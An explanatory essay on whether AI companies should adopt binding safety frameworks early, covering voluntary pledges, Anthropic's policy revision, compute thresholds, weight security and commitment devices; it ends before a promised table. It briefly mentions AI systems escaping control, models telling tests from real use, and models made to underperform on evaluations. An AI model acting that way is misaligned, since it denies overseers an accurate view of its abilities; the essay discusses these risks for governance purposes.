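# Should AI companies bind themselves to safety rules before the technology matures?

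## Company safety rules and the problem of when to write them

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have published rules for handling models that could do severe harm. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. These rules are mostly self-regulation, which means rules that a company or industry writes for itself without a legal duty.

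By their own account, AI companies began writing safety rules before the models they were worried about existed, and before anyone had a settled way to test for the dangers. A company that wrote a rule in 2023 might therefore commit itself to the wrong safeguard, or to a test that measured the wrong thing. But if it waited, the dangerous model might arrive first, and restraint would be much harder once the model had paying customers and rivals were close behind.

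### From pledges to if-then commitments

Company rules range from very loose to fairly exact. At the loose end are statements of principle, such as the seven principles that Google's chief executive announced in June 2018 to guide its AI work. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) surveys many of these statements. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses "soft law" to mean instruments that set expectations a government cannot directly enforce. He argues that many of them are worded too generally for anyone to measure compliance.

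The pledges that seven US companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023 were more definite. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies would have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to weapons, hacking and models' ability to copy themselves. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits,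 study harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies meant to keep their commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. But if a company tests a model, finds that it gives real help with a pathogen, and publishes that finding as far as it responsibly can, it has kept its word on testing and reporting, and none of the eight commitments obliges it to hold the model back.

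A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do about the results. Its core is usually a set of if-then commitments, which are promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filters against misuse or protection against theft. The level of ability at which a commitment takes effect is called the capability threshold.

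Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, uses a simple threshold from Google DeepMind's 2024 framework as an illustration. A model meets the threshold if it can fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. Under a rough if-then commitment based on this threshold, if tests showed that a model could mount such attacks by itself, the company would not release it until stronger protections against theft and misuse were working. The actual framework, as Karnofsky describes it, lists mitigations that *could* be required depending on the tests, which gives the company more discretion.

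Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after the White House pledges. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta". In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to write similar documents. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) commits each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they will keep risks below them. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation suffices, which is a much stronger commitment than any in the White House pledges.

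The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reports that more organisations joined the commitments later. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety.

### Three ways a rule can bind

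It is easy to talk past one another about whether companies should "bind themselves", because a rule can bind in at least three ways.

A rule binds by reputation when breaking it would make customers, staff or governments trust the company less. Every public promise binds a little in this way if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it, but often they cannot. The Associated Press story in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the July 2023 pledges called for third-party oversight without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant, himself an advocate of soft law, reports that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about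 two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring delivery.

A rule binds by procedure when the company's own process makes the rule hard to change, for instance by requiring notice or an independent body's approval for amendments. The Seoul text contains only a weak requirement of this kind. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, and can drop a safeguard without anyone's permission, but they must publish the changes and their reasons.

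A rule is legally binding when a court or regulator can enforce it. Voluntary rules mostly lack this force, but Marchant describes two ways they could gain some. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly commits to a code of conduct and then fails to follow it. In a lawsuit over an injury, a company's failure to meet a voluntary industry standard could count as evidence that it did not take reasonable care. He presents these as possibilities and cites no case of either involving an AI company. If precise promises are the easiest to enforce, the prospect of enforcement may also give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

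In practice, a framework can have one of these kinds of force without another, and the difference between reputational and procedural force matters most. If a framework is very embarrassing to breach but very easy to amend, a company that finds a threshold inconvenient can avoid a breach by rewriting the threshold the week before the model is due.

### The dilemma of control

The standard statement of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid the harmful effects of a technology, he argued, people must know that the effects are coming, and they must still be able to change the technology. The trouble is that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, rebuilds the reasoning as a formal dilemma, which goes roughly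 as follows:

1. Either society tries to control a technology early, by predicting its consequences, or it tries late, by reacting to them.
2. Early control fails, because the predictions are unreliable.
3. Late control fails, because the technology has become rigid.
4. Therefore control fails either way.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change was slow and expensive. Established technologies are hard to change partly because many others rely on them and must change too. There are also political obstacles. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes constituencies that build up around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

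The formal version is stronger than what Collingridge wrote. In his own summary, early control is difficult and often impossible, while late control is "costly and slow". Those are matters of degree, which Croy thinks offers a way out of the dilemma. Most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than they could have forecast the effects of the car in 1908. Within AI, too, some risks are presumably easier to forecast than others. A company can say more in advance about the theft of model weights, which resembles other theft of valuable data, than about a model that works against its operators.

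Collingridge himself advised decision-makers to stop relying on prediction and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which also include keeping several technical options open. Croy objects that correctability costs money, for monitoring as well as repair, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. For example, if people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated what the instruments to monitor it would cost.

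The advice to stay correctable is ambiguous when applied to company rules. It could mean keeping the technology correctable, which favours firm rules because a company can still fix or withhold a model it has not released, but cannot recall weights it has published. It could also mean keeping the rules themselves correctable, which favours loose rules because the people writing them know so little. Bengio and colleagues describe governments as facing much the same problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

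### The pacing problem, twice over

Collingridge's dilemma would arise even if lawmakers worked quickly. Because they don't, there is also a pacing problem, which is that rules tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The usual reference is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter of that book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some activities are governed by obsolete rules and others by none.

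In one of his examples, the US Congress tied its air quality requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard to change. The mismatch was foreseeable, because the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

Marchant's remedies include self-regulation, sunset clauses (which make a rule expire on a set date) and compulsory periodic reviews. Self-regulation is attractive because it is fast. A company can adopt a rule without a vote in a legislature and revise it without formal government rulemaking. Statutes can take a very long time. Marchant recalled in 2021 that some people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only enforceable law could govern nanotechnology, and that the United States still had no law specific to it.

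But a company's own rule can also become outdated. The White House pledges, for example, cover only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". That phrase can be read in two ways, and a careful drafter in 2026 would probably choose neither. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the pledges cover more ordinary models every year. If it moves with the industry, a model is no longer covered once a stronger one is on sale, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

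AI models have improved quickly enough for this to matter. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, a company that reviewed its framework every twelve months would find its models handling tasks about three times as long at each review. Dangerous abilities have advanced too. When Google DeepMind announced its framework in 2024, it described the risks the framework covered as "beyond the reach of present-day models". About a year later, in 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

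A company can revise its safety rules faster than a parliament can revise a law, but only if someone does the work. Karnofsky noted in December 2024 that companies had made few public revisions up to then.

### Which maturity?

People on both sides of the argument talk about waiting until AI "matures", which can mean two things that may not happen at the same time. The technology is mature when its abilities have stopped changing quickly and its uses have settled. The science of its risks is mature when people can measure how dangerous a given system is and how well a given safeguard works. The technology is clearly not mature yet, and the science is much less mature still. But Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people already use leading AI systems every week.

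Karnofsky compares AI with older industries and thinks that mature risk management "could easily take decades". American nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of an accident partly because they look at a narrow class of events, those that damage the reactor core. Drug regulators ask for trials that measure health outcomes researchers choose in advance. When Karnofsky wrote, there were no past incidents involving AI-assisted weapons to study and no example of a system that clearly posed the danger. Researchers may not be able to give well-grounded answers until such a system exists, and by then the risk will exist too. His estimate of decades is a judgement based on the history of other industries, not a calculation, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Still, it would be surprising if the science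 of AI risk management matured quickly by itself. Progress in AI can even set it back, since Bengio and colleagues find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Anyone who proposes waiting should say what they are waiting for. Taking a year or two to see how a new kind of model behaves is modest, but waiting for a settled science of AI risk might mean having no rules the whole time the technology is spreading.

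Whether companies should bind themselves early involves three separate questions. The first is whether to write rules now, while the dangerous abilities are new or still hypothetical. The second is how strictly those rules should bind, and whether through reputation, procedure or law. The third is how a company may change them, with whose approval and for what reasons. A critic who objects to a fixed threshold may accept a provisional one, and a company can publish a rule early while keeping the power to rewrite it on its own.

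## The case for waiting: early rules may fix the wrong constraints

People who want AI companies to hold off do not have to believe that AI is safe. Their argument is about how little a rule-writer can know, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict well which dangers later models will pose, or what would reduce them.
2. So a company that writes a rule now has to take its tests and thresholds from today's systems.
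3. Once the company has published the rule, it persists, even after the systems have changed.
4. A wrong rule that persists does more harm than a good rule that comes late.
5. Therefore the company should not bind itself yet.

This argument warns against premature commitments, which are binding promises made before anyone knows enough to tell whether keeping them will do good. Showing that early rules are often wrong and hard to remove isn't enough to make the case, because such rules would be tolerable if they did little harm. The case also depends heavily on how the harm from wrong rules compares with the harm from waiting, and that is the hardest part to support with evidence.

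### Who holds it, and in which version

Most writers who would hold off entirely are discussing laws. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by delaying, and that "doing nothing may be the best option of all". They would leave most AI harms to the courts, which can apply old standards such as reasonable care to new facts. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, the policy writer Dean Ball also argued for waiting. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he called the bill premature and wanted the dangers demonstrated more clearly first.

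Others make a narrower case for waiting. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and third-party testing because these make sense however AI develops, but he does not think anyone knows enough to write comprehensive rules. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently later.

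The narrower version of the argument dominates the debate over company rules, and none of these writers argues that companies should publish nothing. Its main advocate is Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends published plans and risk reports but opposes rigid promises. Similarly, in the policy itself, Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its progress.

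So the strictest version of the argument comes from a debate about statutes. It needs some refitting before it applies to a company.

### How well can anyone predict the dangers?

Leicht finds little that rule-writers could use to predict where the technology is heading. Spending on chips is not much help, because the same chips can serve many different kinds of AI. Research results are hard to interpret in advance, and outsiders sometimes learn of a breakthrough only when it is in a product. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it first wrote its policy. According to its announcement of the 2026 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company defined its nearer safety levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

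One objection to waiting is that some dangers, such as the theft of model weights, are easier to foresee than others. A more serious one is that unpredictability also undermines the plan to wait. If abilities can jump suddenly, a company that waits cannot be sure it will get a warning. Leicht notes that effects on jobs or growth would be a reliable guide to what needs regulating, but that they may arrive only when it is too late to act.

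His answer is to adopt measures that are useful whichever danger arrives and leave specific safeguards for later. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the version of the argument that favors doing nothing. Poor prediction is a reason to be modest about what a rule contains, but it has little bearing on when to adopt it.

### A rule that aged: counting the computing used in training

The best example of a rule tied to older AI systems is the training-compute threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10²⁶, and so does California's SB 53, passed in 2025.

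Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the choice was sensible at the time. Models had improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power, so a single threshold for training compute could identify the few systems that might be dangerous and exempt the rest.

One problem with a compute threshold is that it catches more models every year. Dickinson and Frazier complain that many more models than legislators intended have crossed these thresholds or soon will. Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, developers would cross a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest existing model in about 17 months.

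Thresholds based on training compute also began to miss some improvements in capability. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its scores rose as it used more computing on each question, which is called inference compute, even when the trained model stayed the same. Ord reports one estimate that using ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as using three to ten times more training compute, though the gains often level off after a few such increases.

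In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. The result depends a good deal on how much extra training would match the effect of each tenfold increase in inference compute. If each increase matches about 5.6 times more training compute, the four increases together match about 1,000 times more, which gives Ord's figure. If each matches only 3 times more, the four together match 81 times more, and the model performs like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well over the European threshold but just under the American one.

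Some measured evidence supports gains of this kind. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that on three science and mathematics benchmarks, an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times more training compute to match the reasoning models. The two thresholds differ by the same factor.

*Beyond Training* (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but finds that writers on the subject still consider training-compute thresholds useful for a first screening. An earlier version of Ord's argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), warned in February that the shift to inference scaling could "derail" governance by such thresholds. By October, Ord was saying only that the shift complicates the thresholds, and that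 regulators need not abandon them because the most capable models will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train.

Some early rules are also easier to correct than others. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute, and the Act allows its AI Office to designate a model as risky based on its capabilities. Ord says that SB 53 does not permit a switch to capability-based thresholds. The two legislatures made much the same mistake, but the EU had left itself a way to correct it. This weakens the argument that because a rule was wrong, nobody should have written it.

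Company frameworks avoid the worst of the problem because their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Still, *The Inference Gap* includes companies' scaling policies among the frameworks based on the assumption that training mainly determines a model's ability. A company might test a model with a modest amount of inference compute and find it harmless, and a customer might then use a hundred times as much on a single dangerous question.

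Supporters of early rules will say that companies should define thresholds by ability and test with generous budgets. Leicht doubts that anyone can yet write such conditions well. He thinks they will be either vague, leaving an expert panel to decide, or so specific that a developer can train its model to suit the test or make it underperform on purpose. General wording can also become outdated. Dickinson and Frazier point out that the US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", and that courts still struggle to apply it to AI. These difficulties are reasons to expect imperfect thresholds, but an imperfect threshold may still be better than none.

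### Do company rules persist?

Lock-in happens when a rule outlasts the reasons for it because it is hard to change. Businesses arrange themselves around a statute, and complying with it creates groups with an interest in keeping it. A bad rule can also spread. In Dickinson and Frazier's example, California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants became ubiquitous before people understood the harm to health.

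Probably the best objection to the case for waiting is that a company policy is easier to rewrite than a statute. Karnofsky made this point in 2024, noting that every change to legislation means a new political battle, perhaps with a different balance of power. If a company can simply publish a revision, a bad rule need last only until the company notices that it is bad.

Karnofsky's later experience suggests that early rules can be hard to revise. He began pushing for the new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and the company released it in February 2026. He describes the process as long and effortful, and says that "we can revise anytime" is not remotely accurate. When he helped devise such policies in 2023, he expected companies to keep rewriting them. He did not expect people to read Anthropic's policy as a set of hard unilateral commitments, which the company would keep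 whatever its competitors did. Many who read it that way saw any loosening as dishonourable, so reputation alone can make a policy hard to change.

It is hard to know how much weight to give a single case, told by the person who wanted the change and got it. A year is very short compared with the time it takes to amend most laws, though it is a long time in AI. Some of the friction was also presumably useful, because outsiders would have had no reason to rely on commitments that Anthropic could drop in an afternoon. Karnofsky partly agrees, since he wants revisions to meet some friction, but less than this one did.

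### What a wrong rule costs

A company might promise to adopt a particular safeguard before it trains any model above a certain threshold, and that safeguard might turn out to be the wrong one.

The most direct risk of an early rule is that it directs effort at the wrong danger. Skilled security staff are scarce, and a year they spend on the promised safeguard is unavailable for other work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention from duller security work that would have helped against many threats. He adds that when staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they tend to comply with its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

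A harsh rule also puts pressure on the people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. If they find that it has, the company may have to stop work for months, so they know which answer their colleagues want. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by a research institute, reports that one justification for the 2026 revision was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare higher thresholds reached, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures. Karnofsky says he felt the pressure, though he does not think the company made an unreasonable call. This may be the worst of the harms, because it distorts the evidence needed to correct the rule.

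A company that gives up a rule also loses trust, even if keeping the rule would have been foolish. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, who said after the revision that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. Karnofsky fears that if a company abandons a commitment that the public finds unreasonable, people may take other safety proposals less seriously as well.

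Finally, a careful company that pauses while its rivals carry on may lose customers and staff to them. The gain in safety may be small, because less careful companies then release much the same models a little later. How often this would happen depends on what the rivals do, which a company can rarely know in advance.

These harms are plausible, but most of them can also occur without a rule. A company without a threshold has the same commercial motive to think its model safe, and outsiders have no stated limit against which to check its judgement. A company can also put its effort into the wrong danger without having promised to do so. Only the harm from breaking a promise depends on having made one. To show that wrong rules do more harm than late ones, advocates of waiting would have to compare the two, and so far they have mostly given examples of harm from wrong rules.

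### Karnofsky's argument against rigid promises

Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword". It will make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future well enough to choose the right commitment, and harder to do the right thing if it did not. So the less confident a company is that it can state a good commitment, the riskier it is to make one. This general argument does not depend on the claim that wrong rules are always worse, and it allows for firm promises where knowledge is good and loose ones elsewhere.

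Karnofsky also thinks a public goal works well when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. An ambitious goal requires more than the company would have done anyway. A goal is achievable if the people who would have to carry it out think they can. As an analogy, he expects a runner trying to beat a personal best to run faster than one trying to beat the world record. A goal is robustly beneficial if it would still be worth the effort if events didn't go as the company expects. When his team drew up Anthropic's roadmap, it asked in which circumstances the company might regret making each promise.

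A safety measure can meet some of the three conditions but not others. Karnofsky thinks that strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) was ambitious and turned out to be achievable, but he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. He thinks the safeguards that Anthropic's policy implied for its higher safety levels were nowhere near achievable in the time available.

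A serious objection to the test is that it chooses goals partly by what a company can manage. If a model is dangerous enough to need a safeguard that nobody can build in time, the test removes the safeguard from the list of promises without restricting the model. The older approach started from what would make the risk low, so it at least raised the possibility of not building the model. Karnofsky responds by stating those stricter requirements separately, as recommendations for the whole industry that governments might one day enforce. He also doubts that strict wording would restrain a company with little interest in safety, because the company would drop the promise once keeping it hurt the company. He may well be right, but his flexible policies depend, as he acknowledges, on a company having people who take them seriously, and outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have such people.

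### What waiting is worth

Advocates of waiting sometimes borrow the idea of a real option from finance, meaning the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that regulators hold something similar when they choose between acting now and deferring, and that deferring has a value of its own because they may know more later. On this view, a rule's benefits must exceed its harms by enough to make up for the flexibility the rule-maker gives up.

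The option to wait is worth much only if time brings information, the early decision is hard to undo, and the chance to act will still be there later. All three conditions are doubtful for company rules. Companies can undo their own rules fairly easily, though less easily than Karnofsky once thought. Waiting also doesn't produce information by itself. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that holding off until the science settles could keep it in its infancy for too long, because trying out imperfect rules is one of the faster ways to learn. Rinehart himself says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection requires someone to run tests and report the results, which is a large part of what companies promise in their frameworks.

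In his essay, Ball argues that waiting would leave it too late to act only if three things all happened: models leapt from nearly harmless to catastrophic, the dangerous models escaped effective control, and governments looked on indifferently for perhaps 6 to 18 months. He finds the leap believable but the combination very unlikely.

This is a useful way to break up the question, but one can be worried without believing all three. If each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three were true. The argument is also hard to extend from laws to companies. Ball expects dangerous models to stay under control largely because developers test them, watch for misuse and stop it. His case for legislators to wait depends on companies taking these precautions, so it can't justify companies delaying them.

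Some arguments for waiting would apply at any date. A Lawfare reply to critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates advanced AI models, notes that complaints about vague terms and under-resourced enforcers can easily become objections to "literally any law". Ball does say what he would wait for, which is clearer evidence that models could cause a catastrophe. But Karnofsky describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low and cannot yet convince others that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky takes this as a reason not to promise a pause at the first serious doubt. The grey zone is at least as much of a problem for those who would wait for a demonstration, since the company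 would meanwhile be selling the model.

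## The case for committing early

People who want companies to commit early fear that a company that waits for proof of danger won't have the safeguard ready when the proof arrives, or will no longer want it. They can believe this and still grant that nobody knows how to write a very good rule yet.

Some of the arguments below are much better reasons for companies to start work on safeguards early than for them to publicly promise to do so.

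### Safeguards take years to build

The clearest example is protecting model weights. Training a leading model costs a fortune, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model cheaply, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and sets out five levels of security. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, while level 5 is meant to withstand a state that has made the company a priority target. RAND concluded that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would require investments, "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to make.

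Companies had a long way to go. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that level 5 could take five years of research and development. The think tank IFP argues that the United States would still be "years away" from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its security depended on doing so tomorrow.

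Suppose a safeguard takes five years to build and a company gets one year's warning before its model gains a dangerous ability. If the company waits for the warning to start work, it will spend four years either withholding the model or running it without the safeguard. Waiting is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to finish the safeguard before the ability arrives.

The estimates are rough, and one has already changed. In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 facility that operators could build today with proven technologies. That shortens the wait, though someone still has to fund and build the facility. The design is also for running finished models, and researchers need to handle the weights while training and changing a model as well.

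A company can hire security engineers without announcing it, so the case for a public promise depends on incentives. Much of the benefit of strong security goes to the people a thief would have harmed, so the company may favor projects that bring in customers. The security team can cite a published commitment when budgets are tight.

Long lead times also weaken the case for some promises. If a company promises a safeguard that takes five years to build for a model that arrives in three, it has in effect promised to pause development for two years. Karnofsky came to think that Anthropic's earlier policy implied something like this. Long lead times best support a promise to begin work, with dated milestones, and only on safeguards that are slow to build. A company can wait for better evidence before committing to a filter that takes three months.

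### Ulysses and the growing company

The second argument is that a promise is easiest to make before there is any temptation to break it. Economists call it time inconsistency when someone prefers a plan now but will not want to carry it out when the time comes. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a person whose preferences about an act have changed by the moment of acting.

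The standard illustration comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his men tie him to the mast beforehand. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits the economist Robert Strotz with first tracing the need for such advance commitments to the way people discount delayed rewards. The philosopher Jon Elster later argued, in 1979, that Ulysses' situation was typical of choice in a world full of temptations.

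Discounting future benefits can reverse a decision. Suppose a company counts any future benefit at half its value, however distant. Next year it can release a model for an immediate benefit of 8, or work on safeguards for another year and gain a benefit of 10 at the end of it. Today both benefits are in the future, so the company counts them as 4 and 5 and prefers the safeguards. On release day the 8 is immediate and counts in full, while the 10 still counts as 5, so the company releases the model, even though it has learned nothing new. If it had discounted at the same rate every year, it would not have changed its mind.

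An AI company's preferences can also shift as more people gain a financial stake in its models. At first it has few customers, and its founders can be cautious without giving up much revenue. Each new model then brings in revenue, investors put in money because they expect the next model, and employees own shares whose value depends on it. By the time a dangerous model is ready, many more people stand to lose from a delay, and some of them have a say in the decision. Founders who foresee this have a reason to bind the company to safety rules while they still control it.

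But why should the earlier decision-makers prevail? Schelling's *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) tells a story that should trouble anyone who cites Ulysses in favor of binding oneself. As a boy, Schelling admired a polar explorer and resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made this decision at bedtime, when he was warm. When he woke cold in the night, he cursed his earlier self and resolved to put the blanket back, but the next evening he was warm and left it off again. Schelling says he still doesn't know whether the plan would have done him good. He adds that a willing spirit may only show that "it's easy to be brave when the danger is remote".

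If a company promised in 2023 to halt a future model, its later managers may want to drop the promise because money has distorted their judgement, or because they now know more about models and safeguards. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which. Ulysses had an easier problem when he had himself tied to the mast, because he knew before he sailed that nothing he heard from the Sirens could make it wise to land.

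The Ulysses argument works best for promises that new knowledge is unlikely to discredit. For example, a discovery could easily justify moving a threshold, but it is hard to think of one that would justify hiding test results from the board.

### Who ties the knots?

Ulysses had his men tie him up and put wax in their ears so that they could not hear the song, and he ordered them to add more rope if he begged for release. A company that can cancel its promise without anyone else's agreement is not bound in this way. Anthropic could do so when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

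A commitment can still help even if it can be broken. Schelling describes Christmas savings accounts, in which people accept lower interest because the bank puts up "ceremonial barriers" between them and their own money, and people who leave the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get out of bed to turn it off. People can still give in, but both devices make it harder when their resolve is weakest.

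A company can partly bind itself by adopting a notice period. If changes to its safety framework take effect only ninety days after it announces them, managers cannot loosen a threshold in the week a model is due. Staff, customers and legislators also get time to object. The company can still make any change it likes once the ninety days have passed.

Board approval takes the decision away from the managers who are running the release. But directors appointed by investors to protect their investment can be as tempted as anyone to put profit ahead of safety. Board approval is a stronger check if some directors own no shares and have the power to refuse.

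Outside review resembles another of Schelling's examples, in which people ask a trusted friend to police their calories or cigarettes. The reviewer needs access to the evidence and the freedom to publish a disagreement. If the company chooses the reviewer, pays them and can end the arrangement, the reviewer has a reason to agree with the company.

Legal commitments can be the most binding kind, but their strength depends on who can change them. A company that puts its promise in a contract with a government needs the government's consent to get out of it. A promise in a corporate charter is weaker if shareholders can amend the charter, because they are among those who gain most from dropping the promise. A statute can oblige a company to follow its published framework, but that achieves little if the company may rewrite the framework whenever it likes.

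All these devices also make it harder to drop a promise for good reasons, so a company might use the stronger ones selectively. It could give an outsider a veto over changes to its duty to test and report, but require only notice and board approval to change a particular threshold.

### One target for many departments

Some safeguards are difficult for large companies because no single team can build them. To protect against jailbreaks, for example, researchers have to train filters that catch dangerous requests, and engineers have to fit them into the live product and keep them cheap to run. When the filters block harmless questions, someone has to handle the complaints and decide which customers deserve an exemption. Companies that sell the model on other platforms have to run the same filters. Most of these people have other priorities, and some may doubt that the danger is real.

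A public target can settle the argument about whether safety work matters. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making the company's models more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been. He also says that publishing an account of the safeguards was useful because, when somebody proposed weakening one, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

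An order from the chief executive could do the same up to a point, and most companies coordinate most of their work that way. But the chief executive can quietly withdraw an internal order when a product falls behind schedule. A public target is more embarrassing to miss, and it stays in place when new managers take over.

The evidence for this argument comes mostly from one insider's account of one company, whose policy he helped design. The mechanism is still plausible, because it doesn't depend on anyone believing the promise is unbreakable. But it would work just as well if the target were badly chosen.

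### Company practice and the standard of care

The fourth argument concerns companies that never made the promise. In American law, people who cause injury by failing to take reasonable care can be liable for negligence. Lawfare noted during the debate over SB 1047 that courts can hear negligence claims against AI developers without a new statute. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan, argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to these developers under existing law.

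Whether a company has acted reasonably depends partly on what other companies do. The policy writer Peter Wildeford describes how this can matter in court in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Several companies adopt a practice to address a recognised risk, experts come to agree that it is good, and it becomes common but not universal. A lawyer can then ask a jury why the defendant did not follow it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) consider how such suits might work before and after governments regulate AI in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. As Wildeford summarises them, their scenarios include a developer that carelessly builds a system that creates a damaging computer worm, and another that fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious users.

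This could matter a good deal when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing between basic, advanced and comprehensive precautions against a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The table shows what each choice would cost the developer, based on his figures. The totals include the precautions and the developer's expected losses in court, which cannot exceed its assets. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

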